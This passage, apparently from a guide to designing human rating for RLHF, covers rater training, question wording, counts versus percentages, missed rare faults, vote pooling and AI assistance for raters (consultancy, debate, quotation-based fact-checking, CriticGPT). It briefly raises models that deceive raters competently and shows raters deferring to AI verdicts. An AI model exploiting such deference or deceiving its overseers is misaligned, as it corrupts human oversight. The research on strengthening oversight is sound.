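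Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. The training seems to have helped, but most trained students still made the wrong choice, so a majority vote among them would usually be wrong too.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option. The journal's current abstract gives 19%, which matches the percentages above.

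Students picked their own training dates, so they were not randomly assigned. Those who trained before the case also scored slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades, and the effect remained. The effect also appeared among students who trained within three days of the case. In that group, 48% of those who trained before the case chose to race, compared with 73% of those who trained after it.

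The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among 57 students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, which was not significantly different from the 57% among students who had trained within the previous 11 days. Sellier and colleagues concluded that the effect had not faded. But the 63% is only nine percentage points below the untrained group's rate, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the effect could also have disappeared by then.

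The case also cannot rule out overcorrection. Withdrawing was both the correct choice and the cautious one, so training that only made students more cautious would have produced the same result. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers argue that the better decisions address the worry that training makes people abandon useful rules of thumb, though they note that this is only one field experiment. They also found that lower confidence did not explain the effect. A stronger test would add a second case where the engine is safe and the team should race.

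### Training people to fit a preference model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied training on a task closer to raters' work. Participants said which of two short routes on a grid they preferred, and an algorithm learned a reward function from their answers. The aim was to make people's choices fit the formula the algorithm assumes, rather than to remove a reasoning error.

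In their driving example, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the game. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, and a rater compares two routes that each stop after three moves, before the game has ended. The left route goes in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, while the right route goes straight towards the goal.

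Partial return is the number of points collected along the route. It is −2 for the left route and −3 for the right one, so a rater who follows partial return prefers the left. Regret measures how much the driving reduced the best possible final score. In a game without chance, this is

regret = best score possible from the start − (partial return + best score still possible from the end of the route)

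At the start, the best possible score is 50 − 6 = 44. The left route stops nine moves from the goal, so its driver can still add 41 points, for a total of 39 and a regret of 5. The right route stops three moves away, so its driver can still add 47, for a total of 44 and a regret of 0. A rater who judges by regret therefore prefers the right route.

The usual preference formula can use either partial return or regret. With partial return, the score gap is 1 in favor of the left route, which gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. With regret, the gap is 5 in favor of the right route, which gives it a chance of more than 99%.

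Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the point values, then tried to move their choices towards one formula or the other. In one experiment, they showed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. In another, they taught people to calculate the number and had them practise with feedback. In a third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

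| Method | People per group | Labels moved towards partial return | Labels moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then label in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then label in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Showing people the quantity worked for both formulas, but it requires already knowing the reward function, which the labels are supposed to reveal. Training is more practical, and it worked well as long as people stayed in the game they had practised.

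The researchers then tested whether the training carried over to a new game by training people in the driving game and having them label routes in a spaceship game with different point values. Those trained on partial return still followed it, but those trained on regret followed regret no more closely than untrained people did. The regret group also reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method than the partial-return group, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then a new game exhausted them. Another possible reason is that untrained people already followed regret quite closely, which left less room for improvement. With ten people per group, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

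In a version of the game with tunnels that send the vehicle to random places, regret differs from the change in expected return, which also counts good and bad luck. The new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to move people towards the change in expected return. It did not do so significantly, but it did move them significantly towards regret. Designers should therefore test a new question even when its intended meaning seems obvious.

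### Consistent labels can still be wrong

A rater who follows partial return prefers a vehicle that drives away from its goal to collect a coin. That is a mistaken judgement of the driving, but the label can still be informative. An algorithm that assumes raters count points will correctly learn from it that coins are worth having. The same algorithm may wrongly learn that coins are bad if the rater follows regret and prefers the route without the coin.

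Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a similar point with a lottery. Winning is better than losing when judged by partial return, but buying the ticket was a poor decision when judged by regret. Both judgments are correct, but an algorithm that treats one kind of label as the other will learn something false. Getting people to label by the formula the algorithm assumes therefore helps it interpret their labels correctly.

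Their results show that this is not always enough. In the driving game, people trained on partial return followed it more closely, but the algorithm learned a worse reward function from their labels than from untrained people's labels. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of working out a unique reward function from partial returns. In the spaceship game, the algorithm learned better reward functions from both trained groups, including the group whose labels had not moved measurably towards regret.

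The experiments also gave people the correct point values, so participants knew what made an outcome good. A rater comparing chatbot answers may not know which one is correct. Someone who believes that a share price ends where it started after rising 50% and then falling 50% will value the wrong answer more highly. Training that person to follow the preference formula more closely, which means a higher β, would make them choose the wrong answer more consistently.

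The difference between the formulas also matters less for ordinary chatbot training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most of this training treats each answer as a single step, which makes partial return and regret effectively the same. The difference could matter more for an AI agent that takes many steps, where a rater might reward a lucky result or a sound decision. Even then, a designer would have to check separately whether the raters can tell which decisions are sound.

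### Test the training on real rating work

None of these experiments trained people to avoid a reasoning error and then measured the accuracy of their labels on AI outputs. A designer therefore has to test whether training works for a particular project, ideally by randomly choosing which raters receive it first. The others can take the same tests on the same dates and receive the training later. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of training from the effect of practice.

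Suppose the training teaches reviewers to allow for how rare faults are when an automatic checker flags a file. The test could include these items:

| What to test | Example | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen items | A checker with different detection and false-alarm rates | Reviewers repeat a percentage they learned in training |
| An unseen type of task | A medical answer that treats a positive test for a rare disease as near-proof | Trained reviewers do no better than untrained ones |
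| Retention | New items six to eight weeks later | The gap between the groups has closed |
| Overcorrection | A batch in which half of the files are faulty, so most flags are correct | Trained reviewers dismiss correct flags |

Unseen items should also test whether raters have only learned a shortcut. In a problem written by Boissin and colleagues, a bat and two balls cost $2.60 together, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. One ball costs 15 cents, but someone who had only learned to halve the tempting answer of 60 cents would say 30 cents.

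The later test should use items hidden among ordinary work, with nothing to remind raters of the training. Sellier and colleagues note that in early studies, training often failed to carry over to new problems unless it was extensive or people knew they were being tested. The designer should also count the raters who leave before the later test. If struggling raters are more likely to quit, the average score of those who remain will rise even if nobody has improved.

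Overcorrection is easy to miss when a test contains too many flawed answers. Suppose reviewers flag 40% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones before training, and 65% and 28% afterwards. In a test where half of the answers are flawed, their accuracy rises from 65% to about 69%, so the training looks successful. But their ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones (d′) has fallen from 1.03 to 0.97, so reviewers have only become more willing to flag answers. If 10% of answers are flawed in real work, their accuracy there falls from 85% to 71%.

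The test also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the racing case (72% against 59%), a designer would need about 190 people in each group if everyone judged one item. Giving each rater more items reduces that number, but less than proportionally, because answers from the same rater tend to be similar. Smaller projects can still detect a very large improvement like the one on the bat-and-ball problem, but finding no difference may only mean that the test was too small.

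### Train everyone or select the best

A designer could skip training and hire only people who already avoid the error. This is attractive when many candidates are available and the error is fairly rare. If only 15% of candidates avoid it, filling 20 places would mean testing more than 130 people, even with a perfect test. If training raised the share to 62%, the designer could train about 32 people and fill the same places with those who then passed.

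General ability tests may select the wrong people. In the racing case, neither Cognitive Reflection Test scores nor grades nor scores on the GMAT, a business-school entrance exam, predicted who would make the better decision. The range of ability may have been too narrow to show a relationship, because business schools select students on such measures. But in Buffardi's study of software students, scores on a cognitive reflection test predicted who would recognise faulty code. A screening test is most likely to be useful when it resembles the rating task and includes matched trap and control items.

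A short test will also pass some people by luck. With four items that each offer two choices, someone who guesses gets all four right one time in 16. Giving those who pass a second test with new items would remove most of the lucky ones. Retesting matters after training too, since a rater who passes on the day of training may fail two months later.

Selecting raters, like removing inconsistent ones, can make a sample less representative of the public. Training keeps the original sample, but a trainer can influence raters' opinions by choosing examples that favour one side. For factual work, a designer can combine the two methods by training all candidates, testing them on unseen items a few weeks later, and giving misleading items only to those who still judge the test items correctly.

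## Set the question, the order of work and the number of raters

A badly designed rating page can lead careful, well-trained raters to the wrong label. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have tested positive in a bowel-cancer screening and asks how likely it is that they have cancer. The rating page states that 0.3% of people who take the test have bowel cancer, that the test detects 50% of cancers, and that its false positive rate is 3%. Response A, always on the left, puts the chance of cancer at 97%. Response B puts it at about 5%. Below them is a single question, "Which response is more accurate and helpful?", next to a tally of earlier raters' choices and a 60-second countdown. Five raters see the page, and the majority's choice becomes the label.

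Response B is correct, but almost everything on the page makes Response A easier to choose. Survey researchers have dealt with problems like these for decades. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because it determines which outputs a system may produce. They find that current projects fall short of survey standards for writing questions that measure the intended quality, establishing whose judgements the raters represent, and combining and interpreting the answers. Outsiders can rarely check a particular project. Lambert notes that by 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

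### Replace percentages with counts

With percentages, a rater has to combine three figures to find the chance that someone with a positive test has cancer:

(0.003 × 0.5) / (0.003 × 0.5 + 0.997 × 0.03) = 0.048, or 4.8%

Counts make this much easier. Of 10,000 people who take the test, 30 have bowel cancer, and 15 of those 30 test positive. Of the 9,970 people without cancer, 299 test positive. So 15 of the 314 people with a positive result have cancer, which is again 4.8%.

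Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They all come from one group of people, so they already reflect how rare the disease is. Counts such as "50 in 100 people with cancer and 3 in 100 people without it" leave out this base rate, so the rater would have to account for it separately.

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) argued that nobody can judge how well people reason about such problems without specifying the format of the figures. When 24 experienced physicians saw the percentages in this example, their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. With counts, 46% of physicians reached the correct answer, and the format helped on all four diagnostic problems they worked on (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999). If the 54% who still went wrong all chose Response A, a majority vote of five physicians would pick the correct response only about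 43% of the time.

Researchers disagree about why counts help. Some think human minds evolved to deal with counts of events, and others think counts make it clearer which group is part of which. The second view fits experiments on the conjunction fallacy in which percentages worked as well as counts, as long as the question made clear what the percentages referred to.

A designer who can work out all the counts for a question already knows the answer and doesn't need a rater. The format is more useful for background figures that apply to many items. For instance, a reviewer of flagged code could read "9 of the last 108 flagged files had a security fault" and would still have to judge each file.

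### Ask about one thing at a time

Survey researchers call "Which response is more accurate and helpful?" a double-barrelled question, because it covers two things but allows one answer. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course on applying survey methods to labelling, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) advise against such questions. They also recommend neutral wording, definitions on the page instead of behind a link, and language that a reader of about 16 can follow.

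Splitting up the questions in a labeling task can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language, using five versions of the task. The two questions appeared on one screen, on separate screens, or in separate passes through all the tweets, and their order varied. Across the versions, 52% to 59% of labels marked tweets as offensive, and 27% to 34% marked them as hate speech.

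The researchers then trained models on each set of labels. The models' accuracy, averaged over tweets with and without the feature, varied by two to three percentage points. When annotators made separate passes, the models did worse on whichever question came second, perhaps because the annotators were tired or bored by then. The experiment can't show which version is best for judging an AI's factual claims, because people wrote the tweets and there may be no correct verdict on whether a tweet is offensive. It does show that designers should test the layout as well as the wording. Small changes in wording can also have unexpected effects, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found with their preference questions.

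On the medical page, the designer can split the question in two, asking raters first whether each response gives a correct figure and then which response the user would find more helpful. For a longer answer, they can list its factual claims and have raters judge them one at a time.

This approach produces more false alarms. If raters wrongly flag 5% of correct claims, and the errors are independent, about 40% of answers with ten correct claims will get at least one flag. The designer should therefore have someone check the flagged claim before rejecting the whole answer. An answer can also mislead when every claim in it is true, for example by leaving out a serious side effect, so raters still need one question about the complete answer.

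### Have raters answer before they see other answers

Each response should appear on the left for half of the raters, to balance out the effect of position. The order of the items should also vary between raters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that this order affects people's judgements. An answer with a mild error may look worse after a perfect answer, or better after a terrible one. If every rater sees the items in the same order, these effects shift their judgements in the same direction, and pooling won't remove them. Giving each rater a different random order turns much of the effect into random error.

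The tally of earlier choices is more harmful. If the first two raters choose Response A, the third may follow them, and the fourth then sees three votes to none. The five votes no longer come from five separate judgements, so the designer should remove the tally.

The two responses can also influence raters, because each contains a ready-made figure. In one item from an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), for example, participants saw a table giving a company's 2020 carbon emissions as 533, read that an AI had given the figure as 523, and had to say whether the AI's figure was correct. Eckman and colleagues use the experiment to warn that such suggestions can introduce automation bias, in which people accept a machine's answer without paying enough attention to the evidence against it. Seeing an AI's answer can also make people more confident.

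On the revised page, raters therefore see the counts first and write down roughly how many of every 100 people with a positive test have cancer. The two responses appear after that. A rater who has written "5" will notice that 97% is far off. If the rater has written "97" instead, there is at least a record of where the error started.

Writing an answer down first could make a rater more attached to it. Some people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong keep their answer even after seeing arithmetic that contradicts it. The page should let raters change their estimate and store both versions. Answering first also takes longer, and a lay rater may be unable to do it for specialised code. That rater could instead write down what the program should do with one simple input.

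### Give more time only where it helps

Ten-second limits made people rely more on belief when judging syllogisms, so a 60-second countdown is risky on a page that requires a calculation. But removing the limit everywhere means getting fewer labels for the same budget. AISI lists this trade-off as an open question for AI rating. It cites decision-making research which implies that people should make very easy and very hard choices quickly, since the easy ones don't need more time and more time may not reveal the answer to the hard ones.

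The choice between more raters and more time per rater depends on the kind of error. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time after one minute and 75% after three. A majority vote of three raters who each take one minute is right 78% of the time, so three quick labels are better than one slow one. On a misleading item, raters might be right 30% of the time after one minute and 55% after three. A majority vote of three quick labels would then be right only 22% of the time, so one slow label is far better.

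Extra time alone will usually not help much, since attempts to slow people down did not prevent most of their errors on the puzzles. A designer should allow enough time to read the item and do any necessary calculation, then test in a pilot whether a longer limit improves accuracy. The pilot should assign limits at random, because raters naturally spend longer on difficult items, which can make slow labels look less accurate. Raters who still can't decide after a reasonable time should be able to pass the item to an expert.

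### Keep reviewers alert to rare faults

A reviewer may read hundreds of sound answers before reaching one with a serious error. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people looking for an object in a picture become much less accurate when the object is rarely there. Later experiments confirmed this. According to *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010), people miss 30–40% of targets when only 1–2% of displays contain one. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

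How often each kind of target appears seems to matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-security game in which players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. If AI review follows a similar pattern, a reviewer who sees many small factual errors could still miss a dangerous kind of error that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

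Part of the effect is that people become less willing to report a target. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 40% when a tenth did. Their false alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4%. A rough calculation from these averages shows sensitivity (d′) barely changing, from 2.3 to 2.4, while the criterion, which is higher when people are more reluctant to report a target, rises from 0.9 to 1.5. That reluctance is bad in a reviewer looking for dangerous medical advice, because a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

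Researchers also suggest that people may miss rare targets because they stop searching too early or, as *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues, because their minds wander. Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people count things as targets that they would previously have let pass. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, examines whether feedback determines which effect occurs. In AI review, the second effect might lead reviewers to flag trivial faults once serious ones become rare.

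*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed: forcing a delay before answering, splitting the picture into two parts, and showing people which areas they had not yet looked at. Adding a second searcher reduced the effect in one study but not in another. Some misses happen because people notice the target but respond too quickly, so a button for correcting the last answer is an easy addition to a review page.

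Planted targets have worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Of 250 ordinary displays, 10% contained a T. The researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, either scattered among the ordinary displays or grouped in the middle. With either arrangement, students found more of the T's in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. In the scattered version, the planted displays raised the share containing a T from 10% to 25%, but made up a sixth of the work.

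A second experiment, with 160 students, showed the method's main weakness. The students looked for both T and O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted displays contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in planted displays, the more the students improved at finding it. When every planted display contained the same letter, students became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. People looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but planted displays didn't make them inspect more of the shapes. Overall, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

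For AI review, this suggests planting several kinds of fault, including dangerous ones that rarely occur. If reviewers of the medical page see only planted base-rate errors, they may not get better at noticing a missing drug warning. The designer should also keep planted items out of the training data and watch for a rise in false alarms. In earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, false alarms rose with bursts of frequent targets. All of this is an inference from studies of people searching pictures. A reviewer may look straight at a wrong statistic and still believe it, and planting more of them would not help unless feedback explains the error. AISI lists auditing by people who rarely see faulty work as a problem that still needs research.

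### Use confidence with care

A simple majority vote gives the same weight to a rater who did the calculation and one who guessed. If raters are well calibrated (right 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure), the designer can do better by multiplying their odds. Suppose one rater chooses Response B with 90% confidence and two choose Response A with 60% confidence each. The first rater's odds are 9 to 1 for B. The other two raters' odds are 1.5 to 1 each for A, which multiply to 2.25 to 1. Dividing 9 by 2.25 gives odds of 4 to 1 for B, a probability of 80%, even though A won the vote.

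This depends on the confidence ratings being accurate. If the first rater is right only 60% of the time when claiming 90% confidence, the probability of B falls to 40% and the majority is the better guide. The designer can use items with known answers to measure how often each rater is right at each level of confidence, and adjust the weights accordingly.

Bahrami and colleagues studied what happens when people share their confidence directly. In a 2010 experiment, pairs of participants each decided which of two brief displays contained a patch of higher contrast, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed. Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than either member alone. Pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better member. Their results fitted a model in which

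sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

where s₁ and s₂ measure how well each person can tell the displays apart. If both are 1, the pair scores 1.41. If one is 1 and the other 0.3, the pair scores 0.92, so the better member would have done better alone. In this model, a partner helps only if they are at least about 41% as sensitive as the better member. Pairing a specialist with a lay rater could therefore reduce accuracy on a specialised question, if the two treat each other's confidence as equally reliable.

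A shared reasoning error is a more serious problem for confidence weighting, because several people can feel sure of the same wrong answer. If four raters each choose Response A with 80% confidence, their combined odds are 256 to 1. A fifth rater who did the calculation correctly would have to be more than 99.6% confident to outweigh them. The formula treats the four judgments as independent evidence, although all four raters made the same mistake. Weighting by confidence could still help if people who fall for a trap are noticeably less sure than usual, as they were on the bat-and-ball problem. AISI lists as an open question whether weighting raters by confidence improves the alignment of AI systems.

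### Discuss the items that divide raters

If one rater in five can show why 97% is wrong, the others can learn that reasoning from a discussion but not from a vote. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 30% chance of getting an item right. A majority vote will be right 16% of the time, but at least one rater will be right 83% of the time. If a correct rater always persuaded the others, discussion would raise the group's accuracy to 83%.

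Real groups can come close to this ideal. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, 26% of unpaid students working in groups of three got the Linda problem wrong. If one correct student were always enough to convince the others, about 20% would have been wrong, given how often unpaid students got it wrong alone.

In a 2014 paper, Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested whether people in such groups follow the best argument or the most confident speaker. They first gave individuals arguments against their answers to reasoning problems. Many people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but hardly anyone switched from right to wrong, and the most confident were as likely to switch as the least confident. When people worked in groups, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. Many of those convinced could then solve new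 problems by themselves, so they had understood the argument.

These problems had answers that one person could demonstrate to another in a few sentences. The medical page is similar, because a rater can point to the 15 people with cancer among the 314 who tested positive. Discussion is riskier when the right answer depends on knowledge that the others can't check, such as a programmer's sense that a design will fail under heavy use. The group may then side with a confident colleague whose explanation is simpler. If nobody in the group has the right answer, discussion may only make everyone surer of a wrong one. If each rater has a 5% chance of being right, 77% of groups of five will have no member with the right answer.

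Small separate groups reduce some of this risk. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a crowd of more than 5,000 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers. These were numerical estimates, where errors in different directions can cancel, so the result may not carry over to choices between two responses. But it suggests that 20 raters in four groups are more useful than 20 in one conversation, since the other three groups won't hear a bad argument made in one.

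A four-minute discussion among five raters uses as much paid time as 20 one-minute labels, so a reasonable plan is to collect five separate votes and discuss only the items on which the raters disagree. If each rater has a 30% chance of being right on a misleading item, the five would disagree on 83% of such items, but on almost all the others they would agree on the wrong answer. A designer should therefore also send a random sample of unanimous items to discussion.

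Each rater should record a verdict before the discussion and another afterwards. On items with known answers, the designer can then count how many raters switched from wrong to right and how many switched from right to wrong. If more switched from right to wrong on some kind of item, the discussion is spreading errors, and an expert should judge items of that kind.

### The revised page

With all the changes, the page for the medical question looks quite different:

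| Choice | Original page | Revised page | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | Percentages | Counts out of 10,000 | Medical problems |
| Question | Accuracy and helpfulness together | Accuracy of each response, then helpfulness | Tweets |
| Position | Response A on the left | Random for each rater | Identical stockings |
| First answer | Tally of earlier choices | Rater's own estimate, before the responses appear | Emissions figures attributed to an AI |
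| Time | 60 seconds | Enough to do the calculation | Short logical arguments |
| Rare errors | No planted items | Several kinds of planted error, with feedback | Letters and security images |
| Pooling | Majority of five | Five separate votes, then discussion if they differ | Puzzles and general knowledge |

Only the emissions experiment used answers attributed to an AI. It is evidence that suggestions can mislead people, but not that answering first protects them. Counts, neutral wording and random order add little work, so they are worth adopting despite the limited evidence involving AI. Planted items, separate claims and discussion take a lot of paid time, so a designer should test them before using them throughout a project.

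Eckman and colleagues recommend testing a labelling task on a few people before it begins, which will reveal instructions that raters misunderstand. A larger trial can then randomly assign raters to the old or new page and compare their accuracy on matched trap and control items. If the new page does better, the designer still won't know which change was responsible. Removing the most expensive change for a random half of the raters would show whether it is worth keeping.

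## Give raters AI help without making them defer to it

Even on a well-designed page, a lay rater may be unable to judge a surgical recommendation or several hundred lines of code. An AI assistant can search for evidence, point out possible faults or suggest what to check, which researchers call rater assistance. This does harm when raters adopt the assistant's judgement instead of improving their own, because their labels then repeat the AI's mistakes, which pooling more labels will not correct.

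Raters are likely to defer to an AI's answer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Confirmation bias can then affect their checking, because a rater who has just read the AI's answer usually has a belief to confirm, unlike a participant in the card task.

### Compare the help with simply trusting the AI

Experiments on AI help often use a baseline called consultancy, in which an AI argues for an answer that researchers assign at random. The AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a rater who always agrees with it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the AI argues for its own answer instead. If that answer is right 75% of the time, a rater who always agrees scores 75%. A new method that gets raters to 70% would score well above 50%, but raters would do better by always accepting the AI's own answer.

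The choice of baseline can decide whether a method looks useful. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), AI judges did better on every task with debate than with consultancy, where a single AI argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also did better than having the judges answer directly when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but otherwise the results of that comparison were mixed.

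Open consultancy is also closer to ordinary review, where people usually know or can guess what the model has claimed. Roger introduced the term in *Open consultancy* (2024) and proposed training the AI to make its answers as convincing as possible, which would make the baseline harder to beat. The experiments below used an AI without that training.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

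In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. But in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they sent the model no messages, and each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

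Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, so this does not show that questioning the model did harm. But it is consistent with people answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. With this strategy, the person would score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79% without catching any errors by examining the model's reasoning. Once a better model correctly answers every question the person can, the strategy scores no higher than the model alone.

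Participants in the 2022 study also answered questions about long stories they had no time to finish reading. The strategy would have been little use there, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. People and the model together still did better on that task than either alone, so the strategy explains only part of the original result.

### Arguments for both answers

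Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that most people could not answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants guessed first, then chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for each answer before the chat.

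The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. Those who had also read both arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

Each participant in the study by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had one question that the model got wrong on its own. According to the longer, first-released version of the paper, participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly. But they also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had right, so they did worse overall than the model alone. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had argued for the correct answer during the chat. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Looking for contradictions may stop working with a model that makes consistent mistakes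 or deceives people competently.

Reading both arguments made people trust the model less. Chatting with the model multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about three, compared with about five for people who had not read the arguments. Those who had read them were also more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, because they also trusted the model less when it was right, which was most of the time.

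### Twenty minutes of checking

Seven minutes of chatting per question left little time for checking, so the main experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge 48 questions each, on the same kinds of subject, over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and revised their estimate. Then they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

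Half of the participants also received six AI-generated suggestions for what to research. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed by one word. The suggestions sensibly included looking up both words. They also included checking whether Lojban had a better way to express the sentence, which would not help participants choose between the two options.

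The model was right on 75% of the questions. People with guidance scored 73% and people without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first wave of 67 participants, the guidance group did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, which offered a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer, the difference disappeared. The guidance itself was part of the problem. For the 12 questions the model had got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

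Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. Many participants treated the lack of contrary evidence as support. One wrote of a wrong answer that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

When a rater searches for errors in an answer and finds none, their confidence should rise more if the search was likely to expose an error. Suppose a rater starts out 75% sure of an answer, and the search never casts doubt on correct answers. If the search would expose seven wrong answers in ten, finding nothing should raise the rater's confidence to 91%. If it would expose only one in ten, as may be realistic for a lay rater reading about evidence law, confidence should rise only to 77%. Across many wrong answers, a rater who weighed the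 evidence correctly would become less confident on average, because some searches would find the error.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, but misunderstanding a difficult subject could have a similar effect. A comparison with people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer would help separate the two explanations. The experiment included ten people who used only web searches. They averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 main participants. The group is too small to show whether the AI's answer caused the bias, but its results don't suggest that seeing the answer helped.

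Giving an initial estimate did not protect people either, perhaps because a guess about an unfamiliar subject is easy to abandon. Other ways of making people think first have worked better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that these "cognitive forcing functions" reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations of its recommendations did. People tended to perform better with the systems they liked less, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

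Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to two simple kinds of help and to questions with two possible answers. They note that participants' motivation may have varied, and that experts or raters whose material is easier to check might show less bias. Their results do not rule out more demanding methods, such as debate over several turns.

### Show evidence instead of a verdict

Google DeepMind researchers got better results from help that left out the AI's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that checks a sentence from a chatbot's answer. It splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. The researchers could hide any of these parts, so they compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of about 70 lay raters for each.

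They report results for the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

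(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) Search results combined with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Search results alone made no measurable difference, so the AI's selection of relevant quotations seems to have helped. A quotation can also help a rater even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The full report moved raters about 15 percentage points towards the AI's verdict when the verdict was right and about 16 points when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, it mostly shifted their threshold for agreeing with the AI. Their ability to tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones (d′) rose only from about 0.85 to 0.95, whereas quotations without a verdict raised it to about 1.18.

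This deference occurred even though every version of the assistant told raters that its information might be misleading. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the full report still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. Showing raters two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance, but they scored only 64.9%. They had twice as much to read as in any other version and may have ignored the reports.

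By a later round, the same pool of raters had gained experience, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full report with a confidence score made them significantly less accurate.

### Use critiques to find faults in code

An AI critique comments on particular faults, so a rater can check each comment instead of accepting or rejecting a whole verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from OpenAI called CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family trained with RLHF to write such critiques. Before this training, contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find.

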